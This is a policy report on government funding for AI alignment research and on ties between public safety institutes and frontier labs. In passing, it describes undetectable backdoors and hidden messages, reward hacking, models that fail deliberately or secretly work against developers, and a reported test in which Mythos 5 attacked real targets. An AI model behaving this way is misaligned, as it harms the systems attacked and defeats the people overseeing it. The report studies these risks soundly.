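Four people who spend 4 credits each get 2 votes each, for a total of 8. A fifth person who spends 81 credits gets 9 votes and outvotes them. Fake accounts could defeat the system. Someone with 100 credits can buy 10 votes from one account, but 20 if they divide the credits equally between four accounts. The team also aims to protect its methods from strategic manipulation.

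Another winner, Michael Inzlicht's project, examines whether a chatbot's artificial empathy leads people to trust it too much in healthcare. Its title includes "deceptive alignment", but alignment researchers normally use that phrase for a model that behaves well in training to conceal different aims.

| Canadian round | Amount | Projects close to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| First small grants, June 2025 | C$1m | 3 of 10 |
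| Two networks, November 2025 | About C$1.4m | None |
| UK-led Alignment Project, February 2026 | C$660,000 for the first year | 4 of 4 |
| Social science and humanities, March 2026 | Just over C$1m | 1 of 8 |

If the eight projects in the last round received equal amounts, about C$1.1m of the C$4.1m in the table went to alignment, or roughly a quarter. The share rises to just under a third if it includes two other early grants, one for automated attacks on language models and one for helping programmers control AI coding tools. By March 2026, around a third of the way through the funding period, CIFAR had announced awards worth about 15% of its C$27m. It may therefore be able to afford larger grants later, although some of the money has to pay for running the programme.

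### Four projects in the Alignment Project

Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project, up to C$1m promised by CIFAR (2025), is specifically for Canadian research. AISI's share of the fund could go to applicants anywhere.

According to Brooks, the four teams each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, and extending all four teams would bring the total to C$1.32m. The C$1m would pay for the first year and about two extensions, unless CIFAR adds money or uses some of it for other costs.

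Canada also adopted a much more specific research agenda than its own when it joined the fund. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement*, the French version of the call, lists interpretability, post-training, evaluation in reinforcement learning and benchmark design. It also includes theoretical work on what overseers can detect in principle. For example, a model might hide a message in ordinary-looking text, or a developer might plant a "backdoor" that changes the model's behaviour only after a particular input. Researchers have shown that some backdoors are impossible to detect in networks with a special mathematical structure, and one of the call's research questions is whether this is also true of more ordinary networks. If it is, even extensive testing could miss a planted behaviour.

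Linglong Kong's project, whose title includes the words "post-training alignment", is the closest of the four to feedback training. He is studying online fine-tuning, or continuing to train a model after release to correct behaviour such as reward hacking. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Kong works, describes this as correcting the model in real time. Kong wants to know whether such corrections can work with few examples and are trustworthy enough to serve as a safety mechanism.

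A negative result would also be useful. If a developer corrects ten examples of cheating, the model may stop cheating in general or only in similar situations. The second outcome could look like success until the model met a new kind of task. Kong's statistical framework would need to distinguish between these outcomes.

Bei Jiang is working on failures so rare that ordinary tests never find them. The difficulty follows from a simple calculation. If a model fails with probability p and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate:

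p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about three times in 10,000. A model used a million times a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

Jiang plans to apply statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events. A common one is importance sampling, in which researchers test dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is risky, and the model fails on 1% of those prompts and never on others. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so testers would need about 100 million random prompts to see 100 failures. They could see about as many by testing 10,000 risky prompts, then multiply the 1% failure rate by 1/10,000 to get the rate in ordinary use. This only works if they know which prompts are risky. A model that deliberately fails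 in unexpected places would be much harder to measure.

Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents. Such guarantees matter because two agents that each behave well alone may still cause harm together. The fourth project, led by the physicist Yonatan Kahn, uses simulated particle physics data. Researchers choose the physical parameters behind the simulation, so they can check whether a network has learned them or found a shortcut. Kahn also hopes to predict how AI learns, generalises and scales. That could help developers foresee how a model will behave in new situations, but also build stronger models.

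### Canada's strategy and its emphasis on trust

The awards are more specific than the national strategy. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, the government promises C$50m for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track new risks, carry out technical research and evaluate models. The strategy doesn't divide the money among these three tasks. Its safety chapter uses "alignment" only to mean making privacy rules consistent with international standards, and doesn't mention interpretability or post-training.

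The Canadian government presents safety mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. It cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. This goal makes evaluation and product certification natural priorities, because customers can see the results. Increasing adoption is a weaker reason to fund research on hidden objectives in AI systems, because few customers would know to ask about them.

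The C$50m is about 2% of the strategy's spending, which BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) puts at C$2.3bn. The strategy gives the same amount to a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI. Alignment researchers might gain more from the plan to expand CIFAR's research chairs from 130 to nearly 200, since three of the four Canadian winners in the Alignment Project hold such chairs. But the chairs cover all of AI, so the strategy doesn't guarantee that any new ones will go to alignment.

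Canada's cooperation with Britain has moved towards testing since the joint awards. In October 2026, the two governments agreed to share information on frontier AI, work on security standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) gives no budget for this work and doesn't mention the Alignment Project.

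Security incidents are also influencing the budget. On 3 December, Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported another C$2m for the institute, days after an AI-enabled attack on government systems. The money is for research on cyber defence, including the security of AI agents, which is closer to robustness than to alignment.

### A large investment in one idea

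Canada's largest commitment to alignment went to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300m to Scientist AI, the system LawZero is building (LawZero, 2026). Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's review of the Canadian budget, gives the shares as C$150m from Canada and €100m from Germany. Canada's share is more than five times CIFAR's total of C$27m.

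The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. LawZero expects its system to act as a guardrail for other companies' models, speed up scientific discovery and help people understand the risks of AI. Such a guardrail might estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high.

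This approach probably has high additionality, because frontier labs make money from agents that carry out tasks and so have less reason to spend heavily on a system meant to have no goals of its own. LawZero also needs far more money than a typical academic project if it is to train a model good enough to judge the work of leading agents. CIFAR gave Bengio C$100,000 in 2025 for related work on monitoring, and LawZero later won funding from the Alignment Project. The large award followed these smaller grants for similar work, although nobody has shown that those projects caused it.

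Bengio and colleagues want an AI system to weigh many possible explanations of the evidence using the rules of probability, but there is serious doubt about whether the calculations are feasible. CIFAR's French call, which cites this approach, notes that even basic inference of this kind generally takes exponential time. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion combinations to consider. A real system would have to approximate, and a guardrail could fail where the approximation is poor. The call suggests proving something weaker, such as that no observer with limited computing power could distinguish the system's answers from the correct probabilities.

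People could also turn a system without goals into part of an agent. If the system can accurately predict the results of different actions, a simple program could repeatedly query it for the action that would best achieve some aim, then take that action. LawZero's design might still be safer than an ordinary agent because people could inspect and restrict that outer program. But its safety would depend on how people used the system as well as on how LawZero trained it.

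Ministers gave both industrial and safety reasons for the investment. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned jobs and domestic capacity, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, mentioned technological sovereignty. These aims could keep the funding going even if the safety results are disappointing. That would help a long-term project, but it could also prolong an approach that doesn't work. The two governments could limit that risk by paying in stages, starting with a test of whether the guardrail catches harmful actions that existing monitors miss.

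### Australia's share of the UK fund

Australia has also funded new methods through Britain. The Australian AI Safety Institute joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute announced £12m in additional funding and several new partners. If that £12m includes OpenAI's £5.6m, the other contributors added at most £6.4m in total, so Australia's share was probably modest.

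Joining an existing fund makes sense for a new institute. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 gave the institute A$29.9m to get started, which would not fund much research if it had to recruit expert reviewers and run a global competition by itself. However, Australia has less control over which research questions the fund supports.

### The European Union buys tests and funds research separately

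The European Commission's AI Office oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, so it needs tests for them now. In July 2025 it invited bids for €9.08m of technical assistance on AI safety. Separate contracts cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and wider social risks. Another contract is for software to help the office test AI agents.

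The contract on loss of control is the closest to alignment research. A contractor might develop a test of whether a model can evade oversight, which would help the office judge how dangerous the model is. The office is not buying training methods. Germany's €100m for LawZero is about 11 times the combined value of all these contracts.

The EU also pays the AI Office's staff, mostly to administer and enforce the law. Some of the technical staff may do useful research, but counting the whole payroll as alignment funding would greatly overstate Europe's contribution.

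European research money comes mainly through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Its 2024 calls included one for "Explainable and Robust AI". Since 2022 it has also supported the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities and companies that studies subjects such as robustness guarantees and how people can oversee automated decisions. This kind of funding can produce new methods, though "explainable AI" is as broad a term here as it is at UKRI.

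France has organised its national effort around testing. In January 2025 it created INESIA, an institute for the evaluation and security of AI, from its cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and a government team of data scientists. INESIA coordinates these bodies and is not a separate legal organisation, so much of its budget is part of theirs. Inria could contribute research on new methods, but INESIA's name and membership suggest that its priority is measurement.

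### China's policy documents and laboratories

Official Chinese texts are hard to match to Western categories because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese budget for AI *anquan* could pay for censorship, cyber defence or research on loss of control.

China has nevertheless included some alignment concerns in national policy for years. The State Council's 2017 plan for a new generation of AI called for the technology to be safe, reliable and controllable. A framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024 listed poor explainability as a risk of AI models and recommended improving it. A second version, a year later, put more emphasis on loss of human control. These documents guide developers and officials but don't provide a research budget.

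Public researchers in China work openly on feedback training. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by a team at Peking University, separates helpfulness from harm by training two models on human judgments. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. The team then trains the assistant to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice, the assistant maximises:

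reward − λ × cost

Training raises λ when the assistant exceeds the limit and lowers it when the assistant is below the limit. Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and no cost. With λ at 1, the risky answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 1. With λ at 2, the risky answer scores −1, while the refusal still scores 1. A single reward model would have to combine the reward and cost judgments from the start, which makes the balance harder to adjust later.

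In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory described SafeWork-R1, a model it trained with a method close to AI feedback. During reinforcement learning, other models acted as "verifiers" that scored qualities such as safety. The laboratory also tested whether safety and general ability could improve together. The verifiers can be biased, like any other AI judge.

Neither project shows how much China spends. Large laboratories combine safety work with model development, and a single team may do both in the same training run. Local governments, universities and companies can also contribute staff or computing. Any total for Chinese alignment funding would therefore be a guess, and a count of published papers would be a better measure of activity than of spending. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, but it is a network of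 existing organisations with their own budgets, so the total is still unknown.

### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India

In 2024 Singapore made Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre its AI safety institute. The institute's remit includes the safe design of models as well as testing, so it can pay for new methods. The government set up the centre with S$50m in 2022, before it took on this role, and the money also covers privacy and other forms of digital trust.

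Japan divides the work between two public bodies. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024 within a government information technology agency, has concentrated on evaluation and published guides to safety testing and red-teaming. The education ministry funds the National Institute of Informatics to build open Japanese language models and study their transparency and reliability. This second programme may be more useful for interpretability than the safety institute's work, and the same may be true of the Allen Institute's open models in the United States.

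South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. Evaluation is a central task, but the staff also have access to the laboratory's engineers, who could also work on training methods. The institute's published remit doesn't specify how it divides its money.

The IndiaAI Mission, which India's government approved in 2024, set aside ₹20.46 crore (about ₹205m) for "safe and trusted AI", or 0.2% of its total budget of nearly ₹10,372 crore. Its first eight projects covered subjects including bias, privacy, explainable AI and machine unlearning. India therefore funds some new methods, since unlearning changes the model itself. But the projects focus more on fairness and responsible use than on models with hidden goals. In January 2025, the government announced a safety institute that would work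 through a network of universities and other partners.

These sums and remits date from 2022 to 2025, and some of the programmes may have grown since.

### A common agenda without a common fund

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an attempt to identify research that rival countries could all support. It came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 researchers and officials, including some from the United States and China. The document divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

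All three kinds of work fit into this scheme. Evaluation belongs mainly to risk assessment. Feedback training belongs to development, where the document treats the difficulty of specifying what people want as a research problem. Interpretability can help assess risks, verify new systems and monitor those already in use.

The case for cooperation is that some safety knowledge helps everyone, including competitors. A better test for loss of control, for example, would help China and the United States without giving either a clear advantage. Methods for making models follow instructions are harder to share, because they can also improve a commercial or military product. The consensus did not commit any government to spending money, so its influence depends on whether funders include its research questions in their calls for proposals.

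The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, gives governments a more practical way to work together. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Governments and other funders announced more than $11m for research on the risks of AI-generated content, which is mostly a different problem from alignment.

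The network has done more with joint testing. Members have run similar tests on the same models and compared results across languages, which can show that a safeguard works in English but fails in Korean. They have also tested agents together. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes this work more accurately. Governments that wanted to jointly fund alignment methods used the UK-led fund instead, or made their own agreement, as Canada and Germany did.

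### Which governments pay for new methods?

| Government | Main commitment with a known sum | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$150m for LawZero and C$27m for CIFAR | New methods, with much broader safety work at CIFAR |
| Germany | €100m for LawZero | New methods |
| Australia | A$29.9m for its institute | Methods through the UK fund; a broader remit at home |
| European Union | €9.08m in AI Office contracts | Testing, with separate research on explainability |
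| Singapore | S$50m for the Digital Trust Centre | Both |
| India | ₹20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI | Applied methods and auditing |

France's institute and Japan's safety institute mainly test AI systems. China funds new methods through its laboratories, but the table omits it because no total has been published.

Outside the UK and US, LawZero accounts for most of the money that governments have clearly committed to new methods, so a delay or failure there would affect most of that funding.

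The terms governments use vary more than the British and American documents suggest. Documents from Europe, China and India mention explainability, though they often mean something broader than mechanistic interpretability. Canada's strategy mentions neither interpretability nor feedback training, but CIFAR has funded projects that explicitly mention reward modelling and post-training. None of its four Alignment Project awards is mainly about mechanistic interpretability.

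## How do public institutes and frontier labs depend on each other?

Public institutes need frontier labs because they can't afford to train leading models of their own. The labs benefit from the state's expertise in cyber attacks and weapons, and from tests that customers have more reason to trust than a company's own. A government can also stop a lab from selling. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

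Each side therefore has reasons not to annoy the other. This could affect access to models, money, computing and staff, as well as the choice of research questions.

### Access on the developer's terms

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. AISI says these agreements give it access to models before release and a privileged view of how companies develop them, and let it support the companies' safety decisions.

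US CAISI works in much the same way. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Microsoft made a similar agreement with AISI, as Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports.

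The American agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, but this isn't white-box access, because testers may still see only the models' outputs and actions. Neither US CAISI's announcement nor AISI's description of its own access mentions weights or internal activations. Without access to these, an institute can run most capability tests but can do very little mechanistic interpretability research.

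The announcement also sets no minimum time for testing. A lab could hand over a model a few days before launch and still call the test "pre-deployment". That would leave too little time for many runs of a test like AISI's Zero Energy, which can take a model nearly two days to solve once.

### How Britain lost access to a model

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026,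 *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The evidence points more towards government policy than towards Anthropic punishing AISI for its recently published account of Mythos 5 attacking real targets during a test. Anthropic had limited the model to US organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access, and the White House's request also covered OpenAI. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time, so unless American testers had already finished with that model, the policy can't have worked quite as the official described.

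AISI doesn't seem to have received a full explanation. In its letter about the matter, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Anthropic gave AISI no reason for withholding the model.

On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so the announcement doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) quotes his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British ministers had lobbied for this access, and a researcher planning a year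 of work on unreleased models can't count on such lobbying succeeding every time.

AISI didn't obviously go easy on Anthropic after regaining access, though an institute in that position might be tempted to. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan's announcement, AISI (2026) published an investigation that treated Mythos 5's attack as a failure of alignment as well as of test security. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. When its researchers restarted the model from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

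Kumari calls the two publications a joint review, while AISI says Anthropic carried out its analysis independently. The distinction matters because a developer that co-writes a report can influence its wording, and because separate analyses let readers compare the institute's account with the company's.

### The American institute stopped publishing

US CAISI, by contrast, kept its agreements with the labs but stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the institute still had no permanent leader. The government had recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

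Two former officials told AP that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, since an institute can get a bigger budget and still lose control of what it publishes.

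According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information wrote in October that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the institute six months earlier. Cairncross's office also asked labs to hold new models back from AISI. His office may therefore affect both what the American institute does with its results and which models the British institute can test.

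Outsiders also could not easily check what the labs had agreed to. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

OpenAI had asked policymakers to give US CAISI more money and support, so none of this looks like an attempt to silence its examiners. A government test can help a lab reassure its customers, but it is much less useful for that if nobody outside government can read the results.

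### What the EU can demand

The European Union doesn't have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation, because since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate large-scale risks. The office can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

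A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum would be €600m.

The Act still can't replace AISI's agreements. It regulates models that companies supply in the EU, so it doesn't give the AI Office a right to test every model before launch, and a company could keep a model out of Europe. The AI Office also has to give a legal basis and reasons for each request. This protects companies from speculative requests, but research often depends on following up unexpected findings. A voluntary partner may let researchers talk informally with the engineers who trained the model, which could be more useful than source code.

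| | AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models that developers agree to share | Models from five large American developers | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Timing | Often before release | Before and after release | Mainly after a model reaches the market |
| Depth | Sometimes with filters off | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Can extend to source code |
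| Can a lab refuse? | Yes | Yes | Not without risking a fine |
| Publication | Publishes many results | Had stopped by August 2026 | Must protect trade secrets |

A government could use voluntary agreements for early research and keep in reserve a legal power to compel cooperation. It might rarely need that power, but an institute could then criticize a company with less fear that the company would stop cooperating.

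### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have also promised private evaluators much deeper access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to host independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The weaker White House accord that both companies signed on 29 September commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't promise employee-level access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

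Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and later reached an agreement with METR. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Training, deployment and safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work |
| METR at Anthropic | Levels of risk, incidents and safety practices | No user data, legal records or details of model architecture |
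| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months; OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be left out |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

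METR's arrangement with Anthropic is among the stronger ones. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic staff can share almost everything with them. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but can ask it to redact information in a few categories defined in advance. Defining the categories in advance makes it harder to claim that an embarrassing finding is confidential.

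Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic's evaluators need to be independent, which means, for example, not taking a lab's funding. Accenture would seem to fail that test, unless Anthropic applies it to only some of its three planned tiers of evaluators.

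At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These claims resemble the steps of a safety case. OpenAI intends the assessments to complement its own. Apollo's six-person team will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

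Apollo is also restricted in publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish that only if it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots without access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and evaluators can talk only to certain staff. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says it worked out the procedures with the evaluators to balance deep access with security, and that the field has no standard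 terms yet. Security is a fair concern, since a leaked training method could be very valuable to a rival, but it doesn't explain why none of the assessments checks whether the company follows its own rules.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, citing its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and access to staff is one of the main advantages evaluators gain by working inside a company.

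Under the agreements, Goodfire can analyse the internals of OpenAI's models and METR can sample versions saved partway through training, but the published descriptions of AISI's and US CAISI's access include neither. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told AP that it is unclear what role government testers have if labs hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a lab can end its arrangement with a private evaluator and hire a friendlier one, whereas it can refuse to work with AISI but can't replace it with another British government tester.

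### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI contributed £5.6m of the Alignment Project's £27m, enough to pay for about 12 of its 60 projects at the average of £450,000 each. Anthropic and Microsoft also back the fund, and Amazon Web Services provides computing credits. AISI gets a larger programme than its own budget would allow, and the companies get research they can use and some recognition for supporting it.

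The selection rules partly support OpenAI's statement that its money doesn't influence which projects win. AISI says in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it considers conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. An assessment panel recommends projects, and a selection board then makes the final decisions. Every project has to pass all five of AISI's criteria, so a backer can't get a proposal selected if it fails one.

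But "certain funders" may add their own scores, and the document doesn't list these funders or how much their scores count. OpenAI joined too late to score applications in the first round, but Anthropic was a backer from the start, so a company could have had some influence over which of several good proposals received money. AISI could settle the question by publishing which funders scored applications and who sat on the selection board. It could also put company donations into a common pool and give the companies no right to score applications.

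The rules on publication are looser than one might expect of a public research fund. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the project, and that projects with venture capital might face extra conditions. Grantees own their intellectual property but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, which could help a lab adopt a good method quickly. A guarantee that no company backer can delay a paper would be easy to add, and academics would have good reason to ask for one before accepting a grant.

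Labs can also influence researchers without any rule. A professor who hopes a lab will pay for the next project may choose not to write about that lab's failures. Nobody has to ask for this, so conflict-of-interest checks at the selection stage would miss it. Public money reduces the pressure only if researchers believe they can get more of it, which is another reason the uncertainty about a second round of funding matters.

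Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and helped set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with over $10m from companies and philanthropists. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. An association of labs now oversees grants for research on its members' products. AISI's panel and selection board are a considerable safeguard by comparison.

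The Forum's 11 grantees included Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty. Apollo now works inside OpenAI, Faculty is Accenture's AI business and leads Accenture's work at Anthropic, and Anthropic has approached SecureBio about evaluations. These organisations may well have earned their grants on merit, and few other funders pay for this work. But it will be hard to find experienced evaluators who have never taken money from a lab, even indirectly. Governments could help by paying evaluators directly.

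### Credits and computing

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200m in model credits to Britain's new biosecurity programme. The credits' maximum face value exceeds the £165m of government money that CNA lists for the programme. Scientists would get powerful models they might not otherwise be able to afford. The companies would get expert users, who may buy access when the credits run out.

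Credits can bias research by making some experiments free and others expensive. A team with a small cash budget and generous credits from two companies will naturally study those companies' models. It may leave out a rival's model or run too few tests on it for a fair comparison. A paper could then report that OpenAI's model did best even though no one intended to favour OpenAI.

Biosecurity researchers may need exceptions to a model's safeguards as well as credits. Some of their questions will resemble those of someone trying to build a weapon, and the safeguards may block them. The company then has to decide which researchers get an exception, which gives it a say in what they can study.

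General computing carries less risk of dependence on the labs. An Alignment Project team can use Amazon Web Services credits to run any model whose weights it can download, and applicants could request dedicated hardware if their work needed extra security. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, as Microsoft is in OpenAI, but a cloud credit doesn't commit a researcher to either lab's models. AISI also has priority use of public computers, so it can do a good deal of work without any company's help.

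A funder could reduce the bias that model credits introduce by setting aside some cash to test models from companies that haven't donated any. It could also require researchers to declare credits as they do grants. A reader who sees that a company supplied £200,000 of free use would then at least know to check which models are missing from the comparison.

### People who have worked on both sides

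Much of AISI's leadership comes from the labs. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. According to AISI, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Other leaders come from elsewhere, such as the chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor.

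An institute can hardly test frontier models well without people who know how labs build them, but those people also bring their ideas with them. In 2018, while at OpenAI, Irving proposed training AI systems by debate in a paper with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei now runs Anthropic, Christiano went on to lead AI safety at the American institute, and debate is the main example in the research agenda of AISI's alignment team. Debate may be a very good idea, but the field is so small that a public agenda can come from a lab's research programme without any lab asking for this.

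Labs can also hire staff away from public institutes. At the exchange rate CNA uses, AISI's £66m for 2025/26 is about $88m. Anthropic's operating expenses last year were more than $12bn, over 130 times as much, so it can easily outbid AISI for anyone it wants. AISI's public account of its staff covers where its leaders came from, but not how many employees have left for labs. That number would help readers judge whether the institute is building expertise or training future lab employees at public expense. A few departures can be useful, because a former tester inside a lab may argue for better safeguards. But someone hoping for a job at a lab may write a gentler report about it.

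Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become director of US CAISI in 2026, but the administration pushed him out after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials had worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government over its limits on military use. Lab researchers who give up their financial stake can still face political suspicion, and others may now hesitate to take such a post.

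Britain's rules on civil servants who move to companies allow departments to impose conditions, such as a waiting period. A long wait would probably deter young researchers from joining AISI. It might work better to bar staff only from evaluating companies that they have recently left or are talking to about a job. AISI could also publish the number of staff who join from companies and leave for them each year, without naming anyone.

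### Who helps choose the questions

AI Forge is the clearest case of labs helping to set a public research agenda. DARPA settled its research challenges by consensus with eight frontier companies and government officials. Ignoring the companies would have been a mistake, because they know where current methods fail. But seeking consensus can give every participant a chance to block a question. A lab might welcome research on why agents fail but be much less willing to support research on whether labs report those failures honestly.

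No evidence has emerged that a company vetoed anything at the workshop, and the officials present had their own priorities. DARPA could make company influence easier to spot by publishing the proposals rejected at the workshop. Each revision of the list is also a chance to ask researchers with no ties to the companies what is missing.

The embedded evaluations provide better evidence of a lab narrowing a question. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI and wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one large training run, which it acknowledged was less than METR had asked for. METR can still set its own priorities within that run. A study of one run could find a serious fault, but it couldn't show how often such faults occur across the company.

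AISI lets applicants to its alignment fund propose their own questions, which is a good safeguard against a lab's preferences. Labs influence the institute's in-house research less directly. Researchers who know they can't get a model's weights or training data will tend not to plan studies that need them. A company can therefore shape the agenda without ever discussing it, and there will be no rejected proposal as evidence.

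### Is this capture?

Critics of such arrangements often speak of "capture". The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AISI isn't a regulator, so a lab can't gain much by persuading it to relax a rule. Capture of a research institute would be harder to see. A captured institute might choose easier tests, delay an awkward report or drop a question that would embarrass a partner.

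AISI may be vulnerable to pressure because the same few companies supply the models it tests, some of the money in its alignment fund and many of its experienced recruits. Even an honest employee might remove a harsh sentence from a report if it could lose the institute access to the next model, because removing it may seem the responsible way to protect years of future research.

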